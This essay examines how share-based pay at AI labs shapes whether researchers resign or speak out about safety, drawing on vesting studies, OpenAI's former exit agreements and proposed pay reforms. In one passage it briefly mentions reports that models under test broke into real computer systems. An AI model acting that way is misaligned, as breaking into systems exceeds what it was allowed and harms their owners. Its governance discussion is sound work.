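Requiring a pay cut also favours people who can afford one. A researcher who has made a fortune from OpenAI shares can accept a low salary much more easily than a graduate who is equally worried about safety but has debts and a family to support, so the same pay cut is weaker evidence of the rich researcher's commitment.

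## How unvested shares affect leaving and speaking out

Unvested shares discourage dissent by making it expensive to resign or risk dismissal. Money from shares already sold has the opposite effect because it makes it easier to do without the job, and a researcher who has made a fortune can afford to resign or take a pay cut.

### The price of leaving

A researcher with an $8 million share grant that vests monthly over four years, with a six-month cliff, would lose all of it by resigning after four months and $4 million by resigning after 24 months. If the share price had tripled since the grant, the losses would be $24 million and $12 million.

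How much these losses hurt depends on what else the researcher owns. Suppose the researcher has $200,000 in savings and, as economists commonly assume, each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person.

| Time of leaving | Wealth after leaving | Wealth if they stay until everything vests | Doublings of wealth given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | $0.2 million | $8.2 million | 5.4 |
| Month 4, share price tripled | $0.2 million | $24.2 million | 6.9 |
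| Month 24 | $4.2 million | $8.2 million | 1.0 |
| Month 24, share price tripled | $12.2 million | $24.2 million | 1.0 |

A rising share price makes leaving harder for someone who has just joined. If the price triples, someone halfway through the grant would lose three times as many dollars by leaving, but the loss measured in doublings of wealth hardly changes, because their vested shares have tripled in value too. The vested shares offset the larger loss only if the researcher can sell them. Before a listing or a private sale, someone with $12 million of vested shares may still have only $200,000 to live on, and a lock-up extends the wait.

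The table compares leaving with staying for the full four years, but a researcher who has already decided to leave only has to choose when. Waiting from month four to month six is worth $1 million, and each month after that is worth about $167,000. A cliff therefore gives people a strong reason to postpone a resignation by a few weeks, even if the rest of the grant isn't enough to keep them.

A rival lab can offer to replace the unvested shares a researcher gives up by leaving, but a university or a small charity can't. Unvested shares may therefore do more to keep worried researchers in the industry than to keep them at any particular lab.

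An employee who objects but doesn't resign loses unvested shares only if the company fires them. With $4 million unvested and a 2% chance of being fired, the expected loss is $80,000, plus any loss from a fall in the share price. But few employees can estimate that chance, and some will probably think mainly about the $4 million.

### Waiting for shares to vest

The clearest evidence that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs comes from chief executives. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) studied 723 firms that suddenly removed the vesting periods on their stock options because of a change in American accounting rules. Chief executives who left could then keep 33% more of their options, and the rate of voluntary departures rose from 5% to 21%.

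The rule took effect at different times for different firms, depending on when their financial year ended. In a summary of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, the three economists note that firms had chosen their year-end dates years earlier, and that those with early and late dates had the same turnover before the rule took effect. The chief executives are therefore unlikely to have left for some unrelated reason.

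Ordinary employees also respond to unvested options, mostly by delaying their departure. In *The Option to Quit*, Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) studied companies that gave options to a large part of their workforce. While the options were unvested, annual turnover fell by about 2 percentage points. If a typical firm loses 20% of its staff each year and half of all staff hold options, that means about a fifth fewer departures among the holders. But in the year after the options had fully vested, extra departures offset 87% of the reduction. The options had an effect only when the stock market had risen since the grant, as we would expect if employees were staying for the money.

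*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses data on individual employees to estimate that option holders' quitting rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. It also estimates that people had delayed leaving by three to five months. The effect was larger for people with more valuable options.

A delay of a few months could matter at a frontier lab, which may finish and release a new model in that time. But a worried researcher who stays can use those months to object from inside. These studies also cover departures of every kind, and someone who resigns on principle may be less willing to wait than someone changing jobs for better pay.

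There is a hint of the same pattern in AI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years there and presumably after their stock had vested. But people who have been at a company for years have also had more time to become disillusioned with it.

### Stock options and silence about fraud

Evidence on speaking out comes mainly from accounting scandals. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misreport their finances use stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet. According to a summary by the legal commentator Posner (2016), the study analysed 784 shareholder lawsuits at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011.

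| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all company stock |
|---|---|
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |

Among the companies that misreported, stock option grants during the violation were 1.37% at those with a whistleblower and 2.44% at those without one. Call and his co-authors conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a financial reason to stay quiet. Exposing inflated profits usually lowers the share price, which makes the employee's own options less valuable.

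They also concede that the evidence is "circumstantial", because they could not observe why anyone spoke up or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), discussing the paper, used the same word and called the evidence puzzling in several respects. One puzzle is that a single whistleblower can expose a fraud, so options would have to deter almost everyone who knew about it. Companies that grant many options may also differ in other ways, such as having younger staff or fewer people who see the accounts.

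An experiment gave a different result. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, an unpublished draft, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people who had received stock options to imagine finding out that a senior manager was committing accounting fraud. In the scenario, options made up about 80% of their yearly pay. The first quarter of the options would vest the next day for some participants and in four years for others. The options were either worth something at the current share price or worth nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

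People with valuable options about to vest had the most to protect, yet they were the most willing to report, averaging 6.04. Those with worthless options that vested in four years averaged 5.80, and the other two groups of option holders averaged about 5.4 or 5.5. Option holders as a whole averaged 5.69, which was not significantly lower than the 5.85 average of a separate group whose scenario involved no options.

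But these participants risked very little by reporting. The hotline was anonymous, and people whose options vested the next day could wait a day. About 65% of those with options about to vest said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, and most of the people asked knew this was insider trading. People also tend to overstate their courage in imaginary situations. The experiment is a reason to doubt that options always keep people quiet, but it is weak evidence about how someone would act if they had to give up millions of dollars.

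Warnings about AI also affect the share price differently from reports of accounting fraud. News that a company's profits were false makes it less valuable, but news that its models could be dangerous may also suggest that they are powerful. Anthropic still listed at a very high price about ten weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning. General warnings about AI therefore seem to cost shareholders little, though evidence that a particular model was unfit for release would probably cost them more.

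### When OpenAI put vested shares at risk

After four years, the researcher with the $8 million grant could leave and criticise the company without losing any shares. But until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork put even vested shares at risk for departing employees who wanted to speak freely.

Vox published the details that month. Extracts in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describe an agreement that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for life. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign stood to lose equity they had already earned. Someone with the $8 million grant who left after four years would have risked all of it to speak openly, when without the agreement they would have risked nothing. The threat was therefore greatest for the longest-serving employees, who were also likely to know the most.

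Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who had lost confidence that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. Futurism reported that he had to give up what was probably a huge sum of money by refusing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign.

Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that leaked documents containing such terms carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. The signatures don't prove that Altman read the terms closely, but they made his explanation harder to accept. OpenAI may well be right that it never took back anyone's shares, but the threat could work without being carried out, since people who signed to protect their shares had promised to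 keep quiet.

OpenAI then dropped the policy. According to Quartz, the company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

Less than two weeks later, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) called on AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Its first principle is that a company should not ban risk-related criticism or retaliate for it by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The letter also points out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many AI risks are not yet regulated.

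Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Unvested shares may have been one reason for the difference, but current employees also risked losing their jobs and their relationships with colleagues.

Former staff became bolder after the policy ended. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The lawsuit gave them a new occasion to speak, so we cannot attribute their boldness to the new exit terms alone.

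OpenAI has also reduced the cost of leaving early by dropping its vesting cliff. Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their job before receiving any equity. It presumably had ambitious projects in mind, but the change also protects a new employee who contradicts a manager. With an $8 million grant that vests monthly and has no cliff, a researcher who leaves after four months keeps about $670,000 but still gives up more than $7 million.

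### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had no such protection when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He was two months short of the vesting cliff, so he gave up every share in his grant. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry, so he was not joining a rival that could make up the loss.

He could have kept the first part of his grant by waiting two months. If the grant had been worth $8 million, that part would have been worth $1 million. He could also have easily justified waiting by telling himself that a short delay would make little difference to the world. His decision is therefore a clear exception to the usual pattern of leaving just after shares vest.

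Coxon's OpenAI shares may have given him enough money to leave, though he has not said publicly how much they are worth. They also gave him a continuing financial interest in the industry. If his warning had led governments to slow every lab down, his remaining shares would probably have lost value, whereas damage to Anthropic alone might have helped OpenAI. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which would be surprising from someone trying to help OpenAI.

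Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought people at the lab sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. He was disputing his colleagues' judgement about where the race would lead, whereas a typical whistleblower reveals misconduct.

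Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees did so within a couple of days, while the company was preparing to list its shares. But in his reply endorsing Coxon's warning, Evan Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's accusation that it was not acting responsibly. The colleagues supported the wider warning about AI more clearly than the accusation against their employer.

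Even so, it was awkward to say this weeks before a listing that would make many of them rich. If a large unvested holding were enough to silence anyone, Hubinger would have had a strong reason to say nothing.

### Petitions, policy and dismissals

A much larger group of employees at the leading AI companies had spoken up on 28 July 2026, when they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324.

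Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. One of the researchers' main concerns was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for mechanisms that could be used later and does not ask anyone to slow down now.

Signing the letter was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The next day Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees who sign the same letter as their chief executive are not really defying the company. The proposal would also apply to every lab, so it need not disadvantage any one of them.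 The signatures are good evidence that concern is widespread among well-paid staff, but weak evidence that those staff would accept a large loss to act on it.

Some researchers have gone further and opposed their employer's policies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

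It is unclear how much the researchers influenced the companies' policy positions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now thought inevitable. People who campaign for a change also tend to overestimate their part in it. But an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

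On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi interpreted the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI will tolerate only so much dissent. But any lab with dangerous technology has a legitimate interest in preventing leaks.

The dismissals could still discourage dissent. Other employees probably can't tell exactly what the three did, so a cautious person may avoid anything that might resemble it. If a researcher with $4 million of unvested shares raises their estimate of the chance of dismissal from 2% to 5%, the expected cost of objecting rises from $80,000 to $200,000. The risk is greatest for someone who wants to publish specific evidence, because it is usually confidential.

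Alarm inside the labs continued after the dismissals. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

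This happened five days after Anthropic's listing, but the listing is unlikely to explain it, because staff at OpenAI, which is still private, had the same fears. Employees can also hold beliefs about unreleased models without being willing to resign over them.

### Why more people speak now

In 2026, staff at frontier labs criticised their employers' plans and called for regulation while holding highly valuable shares, so wealth doesn't silence everyone. But we can't tell from these cases how many people stayed quiet because of their shares, since we only see those who spoke. If 20 researchers at a lab speak out, there could be five or 500 others who wanted to but didn't.

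The researchers we hear from are also unusual. Curi describes some of them as among the most highly paid and sought-after scientists in the world, with vesting schedules that favour them. A lab that dismissed one would lose a scarce expert, perhaps to a competitor, and might upset others it wants to keep. These researchers may speak out because they have savings or because they have bargaining power, and the two usually go together. A new employee with an ordinary role, no savings and a large unvested grant has neither, so what a famous colleague says online is a poor guide to the pressure on that person.

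Alarm has also grown as models have become more capable. Employees who kept quiet in 2024 may have spoken up in 2026 because they were more frightened, especially after that summer's news that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Over the same two years, OpenAI dropped its threat to vested shares, many employees became much richer, and executives began to talk about slowing down. Any of these changes could have increased public dissent, so comparing 2024 with 2026 can't isolate the effect of shares.

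Growing alarm among researchers could hide an effect of unvested shares on speaking out. Suppose a lab had 100 seriously worried researchers in 2024, and 10% of them spoke out. By 2026 it has 600, but larger unvested holdings have cut the proportion who speak out to 5%. The number speaking out has tripled from 10 to 30, even though each worried researcher is half as likely to do so.

### A test around vesting and sale dates

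We can use vesting dates to separate the effect of shares from the effect of news. An alarming test result reaches everyone at a lab at about the same time, but each person's vesting cliff depends on when they joined. So in any given month, we can compare researchers just short of the cliff with those just past it. At a lab with a six-month cliff, we would compare people who have worked there for roughly four or five months with people who have worked there for seven or eight.

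If unvested shares keep people from leaving, resignations should be rare just before the vesting cliff and jump just after it. That jump alone would not show that anyone who wanted to resign over safety had waited, because people who leave for ordinary reasons also wait for their shares to vest. If the lab had asked employees about AI risk when they joined, we could see whether the jump was larger among those who had been seriously worried, and whether they went to another lab or left the industry.

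The test needs a large sample. Suppose that 1% of researchers resign in a typical month before the cliff and 2% do so afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a lab would need about 2,300 researcher-months of data from each period, which it could get by following 800 researchers for three months before the cliff and three months after. Resignations over safety are much rarer. If they rose from 0.1% to 0.2% a month, the lab would need about ten times as much data, more than any single lab is likely to have.

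Internal objections would therefore be a better measure, if enough researchers make them. A lab could count formal safety complaints, requests to delay a release, and dissenting notes on evaluations. An outsider could run a rougher version with the named signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", using public career profiles to find when they joined and comparing signing rates before and after the cliff. Signing was fairly safe, so finding no difference would not rule out an effect on riskier dissent.

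When shares vest, a researcher can leave without losing them but remains just as exposed to a fall in the share price until they sell. If objections rise after vesting, fear of losing the shares was probably holding people back. If objections rise only after people are free to sell, exposure to the share price is the more likely reason they kept quiet. Asking the same people for their private estimates of the danger would help to show whether the stake had affected what they believed or only what they were willing to say.

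The comparison should include everyone who is allowed to sell, whether or not they do. The most worried people may be the quickest to sell, so if we looked only at sellers, we might mistake their existing worry for an effect of selling.

Anthropic's next large sale date will come after its 2026 earnings report. The date is the same for all employees except the founders, so the comparison group would have to come from another lab. Suppose the proportion of researchers who raise a formal objection in a month rises from 2% to 5% at Anthropic after that date, and from 2% to 3% at OpenAI over the same period. News that affected both labs could explain one percentage point of Anthropic's increase, leaving two that might be due to the sales. Something that happened only at Anthropic, such as a worrying new model, could also explain those two points, so repeating the comparison at later sale dates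 would help.

OpenAI's decision to drop its vesting cliff allows another test, because researchers hired shortly before the change had to wait for their first shares and those hired shortly afterwards did not. If the cliff had been keeping worried newcomers from leaving, more of the later group should have resigned in their first few months.

Only the labs have most of this information, and they might not want to publish an unfavourable result. An outside research group could hold the data and commit to its predictions before each date. Employees would have to trust that group completely, because they could lose their unvested shares if their managers saw a record of who objected and when.

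## Changing the form of pay

A lab could pay its researchers as much as it does now but change what they gain from a launch or lose by objecting to one. It could pay in cash instead of shares, encourage people to give the money away, soften the terms for those who leave, or delay payment for years. Some of these changes would fix one problem but make another worse.

### Cash for people who judge risk

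Since 2024 some people in AI safety have argued that labs should pay their risk evaluators in cash, so that evaluators don't lose money by raising the alarm. In the earlier example, supporting a delay had an expected cost of $1 million for the head of an evaluation team who owned shares. Paying that person in cash instead would remove this cost.

The proposal aims to keep pay from altering researchers' beliefs and to reduce what they lose by dissenting. The experiments with investment advisers support it indirectly. A commission biased the advisers' advice more when they knew about it before looking at the evidence, and an evaluator who has never owned shares has no such payment in mind when looking at the evidence.

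An evaluator on a cash salary could still lose a promotion, or their job, by annoying managers who own shares. Auditors face a similar pressure. American rules forbid them to own shares in the companies they audit, but those companies still pay their fees. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning $52 million from the company in 2000.

The easiest objection to answer is that replacing shares with cash would be too expensive. According to a 2024 estimate, a mid-level researcher at a large lab earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. At that rate, paying 50 evaluators cash instead of shares would cost about $28 million a year, less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if pay has risen tenfold since 2024, the cost would be less than two days of that revenue.

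Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would make them harder to recruit. Suppose two colleagues each receive $1 million, one in cash and the other in shares priced at $10. If the share price reaches $80, the second has $8 million. A candidate who expects such growth will want shares or much more cash. The policy would attract evaluators who are less optimistic about the company or less interested in getting rich. That might be an advantage, but it would also shrink the pool of candidates.

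Other objections to separate pay concern how colleagues would treat the evaluators. A warning is more persuasive inside the company when it costs the speaker money too. Evaluators on the same contract as everyone else may also seem like part of the team, so colleagues might be more willing to accept an expensive verdict from them. Separate pay could make evaluators a lower-status group of outsiders.

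Supporters of cash reply that an evaluator's apparent loyalty shouldn't matter, because a lab should estimate the danger objectively and then follow rules it set in advance. Real labs fall well short of that, and a warning achieves nothing if everyone ignores it. But an evaluator biased by owning shares may never give the warning. Shares would make warnings more convincing with little downside if evaluators were incorruptible, but because ordinary people can be swayed, cash looks like the safer choice.

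A lab could evade the policy by defining "evaluator" narrowly. Executives often have more influence over a release than the people who run the tests, and they own far more shares. Job changes are also a practical problem, because a researcher who moves from training models to evaluating them keeps their old shares, and a lock-up may prevent them from selling.

### Joe Carlsmith's shares

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He put the chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He thought that no company should be allowed to impose such a risk, but that he could probably do more good by working at Anthropic.

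Carlsmith described several precautions. He planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value. He had agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI and would need its approval only to write about his own work there. If he lost that freedom in practice, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to stay in touch with people who held different views. He still acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

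One reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking shares at all, saying that a basic precaution in such a job would be to make sure you won't lose a fortune if you conclude that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it, but that the amount was too large to turn down casually. He could donate much of it, and he also valued security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and being able to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

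He also distinguished paying safety staff in cash instead of shares from asking them to give up their shares without compensation. If a lab replaces the shares with the same amount in cash, safety work stays as attractive as other work. If safety staff give up their shares and get nothing in return, they take a large pay cut that their colleagues don't, and researchers who care about both safety and money may choose to work on capabilities instead. The argument for cash therefore doesn't support asking individuals to refuse their shares.

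An Anthropic employee said in the discussion that their shares barely affected their decisions. They could hardly remember thinking about them when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money, and believed that their social circle biased them far more. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Research on motivated reasoning supports that reply, because people who reason this way don't feel biased. But the employee may well be right about the social circle, and paying evaluators in cash wouldn't reduce that bias.

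Readers also disagreed about whether owning shares or declining them makes a warning more credible. An employee with shares can tell colleagues that they are all giving up the same thing. Outsiders often can't tell what is good for the company, and many assume that talk of extinction is marketing. Someone who mainly addresses the public therefore has more reason to avoid owning shares than someone who mainly addresses colleagues.

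### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, to philanthropic causes. But the company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when, how much, or to whom they will give.

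A founder who gives away 80% of $19.9 billion in shares keeps about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price then costs them $0.4 billion instead of $2 billion, though that is still a tenth of their wealth if everything they keep is in Anthropic shares. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' joint 50.1% of the shareholder vote is cast. That could be good for safety, since the founders would have the same control with less to gain personally.

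About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches the shares that longer-serving employees pledge three to one, and those that newer employees pledge one to one. The employee who replied to Carlsmith's critic wrote that the match covers up to half of an early employee's shares and up to a quarter of a later employee's.

Matching can make the conflict of interest worse. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half. They keep $5 million, and charities will receive $20 million, including the match. A 10% fall in the share price now costs the employee $0.5 million and the charities $2 million. Let v be how much the employee values a dollar for the charities compared with a dollar of their own. The fall is then as bad for them as losing

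0.5 + 2v

million dollars. Without the pledge they would have lost $1 million. So if v is above 0.25, the employee has more reason to protect the share price after the pledge than before it. For a newer employee who pledges a quarter with a one-for-one match, the same happens when v is above 0.5.

The same employee argued that refusing shares wouldn't help much either. Colleagues will fund many of the causes this employee cares about, so the employee would want Anthropic to succeed even without owning any shares. The sums are large enough to make this plausible. Canelakes reports an estimate that the company's charitable fund, staff pledges and matching shares were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Within days, a fall in the share price had reduced that by $12 billion. Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. The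 next threshold is reportedly near $124.50 a share, and the price came within $1.50 of it on 3 December. Crossing it could bring charities more than $40 billion in new shares, so anyone who cares about those charities has a reason to dislike a delay.

A gift of shares stays tied to the share price until the charity sells them. That will take time at Anthropic, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Donors can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them recommend grants later and have no annual payout requirement.

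Pollard also reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early Anthropic backers who fund AI safety work among other causes, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. This removes the private gain, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, it will have more to spend when Anthropic does well.

Selling all of one's shares would sometimes do little to remove a conflict of interest. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the AI policy analyst Holden Karnofsky explained why his wife, Anthropic's president, had not given up her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran, even if she owned none of it.

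Jay Bailey, who was considering safety jobs at several organizations, made a stricter promise. If Bailey joined a frontier lab, Bailey would donate any pay above what a less lucrative job would have offered. With a lab salary of $800,000 and an alternative of $200,000, that would mean giving $600,000 a year to charity. Bailey told close friends about the promise and publicly invited people to ask whether Bailey was keeping it.

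Bailey became less interested in the lab job almost immediately after making the promise, before there was any money to give away. Bailey had not previously noticed that the pay was part of the job's appeal. This is one person's introspection, but it suggests a simple test for other applicants, who could imagine giving away the extra pay and see whether the job still looks like the best way to reduce risk. The promise works against bias in the decision to join, which most other reforms don't address, but it is easy to evade because the donor chooses both the comparison job and the charity.

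### Working for charity

A lab could also make donations part of the reward for good work. *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity* describes an online experiment in which donations to a charity of the worker's choice raised productivity by 13%. The effect did not depend on the size of the donation or on whether it was a lump sum or tied to performance. Workers who started out slow improved by 30%, while those who were already productive did not respond.

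*Working for the “warm glow”* (Imas, 2014) found that people worked harder for charity than for themselves when the stakes were low. Raising the stakes increased effort only among those working for themselves, which eliminated the difference. The results fit the idea that people enjoy the act of giving and care less about how much they give.

If AI researchers are similar, a small donation scheme would motivate them about as much as a large one. The earlier calculation about matching may exaggerate the conflict, because it assumes that donors care about every extra dollar their charity receives. But these experiments involved small sums, and someone who hardly cares whether a charity gets one cent or ten may still care whether it gets $2 million or $20 million.

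Donation-based pay may also put people off joining. In *Opting-in to Prosocial Incentives*, Schwartz, Keenan and colleagues (2017) invited about 1,000 households to bring their recycling to a collection point. They offered some households cash, and others the same cash to either keep or donate to an environmental cause. Of the households offered plain cash, 5.3% took part, compared with only 1.6% of those offered the choice. At the highest payment, $25, the figures were 13% and zero.

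These percentages come from only 23 and 7 households, but a second experiment with 1,345 online workers gave a similar result. Fewer people accepted an extra task when they could donate the pay, and fewest when they had to donate it. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that people avoid situations where they would feel pressure to be generous. In the Swedish blood donation study, by contrast, a charity option seemed to help, though the task there was already a good deed.

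People also care why an employer is being generous. In a field experiment with about 3,000 workers, published in 2021, Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found that donations could reduce effort when the employer appeared to be using them to get more work out of people. A lab that advertises a donation match mainly as a recruitment perk could provoke the same suspicion, and might do better to present the match as something it would do anyway.

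### Making it cheaper to leave

Shorter vesting cliffs help newcomers, but they do little for someone with years of unvested shares. A lab could instead let shares keep vesting after a researcher resigns over safety. If the shares vested for another year, someone who left halfway through the $8 million grant would give up $2 million instead of $4 million. Many companies already have similar "good leaver" terms that let people keep some unvested shares when they retire or fall ill.

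Deciding who qualifies is difficult. Anyone planning to leave for a better job could say they were worried about safety, and the lab could reject a sincere claim from a critic it disliked. An outside panel could judge the claims, or the lab could offer the same terms to everyone. That could be expensive, since chief executives left far more often once they no longer had to wait for their options to vest.

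Continued vesting also leaves former employees with a stake in the company they may want to criticise. If their warning cuts the share price by 10%, they lose 10% of the value of the shares still to vest. The lab could avoid this by fixing the value of those shares on the day the employee leaves and paying it in cash, with no condition that the employee stay quiet. OpenAI's old exit agreements had such a condition, under which departing employees could lose vested equity if they didn't promise not to criticise the company.

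A lab could also lose the people most likely to object if leaving costs them less money. If ten worried researchers leave instead of staying to argue, the lab's next decision to release a model may be worse. Protecting people whom the lab dismisses after they raise a safety concern avoids this problem, because it makes objecting from inside the lab less risky without rewarding anyone for quitting. Here, too, someone independent would have to judge why the lab dismissed them.

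### Selling early and capping the gain

Diversification (selling some shares and investing the money elsewhere) reduces a researcher's stake in the company without reducing their pay. A researcher whose entire wealth is $44 million in Anthropic shares loses 10% of it when the price falls by 10%. After selling the 45% of their shares that Anthropic's lock-up releases first, they would lose 5.5% from the same fall, ignoring tax.

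The timing of share sales affects how much risk a researcher will accept. In the earlier example, a researcher who thought only about money preferred to release a model if the risk of an accident was below 10%, and planning to sell 45% of the shares after the release raised that threshold to about 18%. If the researcher sells the same shares before the decision, the threshold stays at 10%, because the sale reduces the potential losses from a delay and from an accident by the same proportion. Money then matters less to the decision. A lab that wants its staff to diversify should therefore have them sell on a fixed schedule, well before any particular launch.

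The effect of selling shares also depends on what the seller buys instead. Someone who sells Anthropic shares and buys a chipmaker's has less financial reason to worry about a delay at Anthropic, but nearly as much to oppose a law that slows the whole industry. Carlsmith noted that he already owned other shares whose value rises and falls with AI.

A cap on returns changes the incentive differently. Suppose an employee's shares can pay out no more than $80 each, and the market price is $120. A delay that cuts the price to $108 costs the employee nothing, since the shares still pay $80, but an accident would make them worthless. An employee who thinks only about money would then prefer to delay if there is any risk of an accident. But when the price is $60, the cap has no effect, and the threshold is 10% again.

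OpenAI used such a cap from 2019. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An investor who put in $10 million could still receive $1 billion, so the cap left a strong incentive to hurry. In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI planned to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in less than four years. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

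This history shows that a company can remove a cap just when it is about to limit gains. A binding cap would also make recruitment difficult for any lab whose rivals offered unlimited gains. The history is not evidence about how caps affect safety, because nobody can say what OpenAI would have done without one.

### Waiting for the money

Banks have tried harder than any other industry to make pay depend on long-term results. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both banks then collapsed. Regulators responded by making senior bankers wait years for much of their bonuses. They also encouraged or required clawbacks, which let an employer take back pay.

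Some evidence links deferred pay to caution. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal studied 371 American bank holding companies. Banks whose chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and deferred pay, relative to shares, had a lower risk of default and performed better during the financial crisis. These executives were owed fixed sums, which they could lose if the bank failed but which would not grow if a gamble succeeded. The study shows only a correlation, and cautious boards may choose both cautious executives and this kind of pay.

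Experiments are less encouraging. Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper gave Indian loan officers bonuses that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones. The officers examined applications more carefully, but the effect was weaker when they had to wait three months for the money. Delaying pay can thus weaken good incentives as well as bad ones. In a laboratory experiment by Bank of England researchers, the threat of losing a bonus after bad results reduced risk-taking, but much less when people had to reach a high target to earn the bonus. An AI lab that deferred pay but still rewarded staff for meeting launch dates might get a similarly weak result.

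Longer deferral isn't always better, even in theory. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp analysed how a bank would redesign pay in response to compulsory deferral. Moderate delays can make managers more careful, but very long ones have the opposite effect, because motivating managers becomes so expensive that the bank accepts less careful work. Competition for staff also limits what regulators will demand. Britain used to make its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses, but cut the period to four years in 2025.

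Clawbacks could address the problem of people selling before an accident. In the example above, if the lab could recover the proceeds of the 45% that the researcher sold, the threshold for releasing would fall from 18% back to 10%. If it could also recover past pay worth as much as the whole shareholding, the threshold would fall to 5%.

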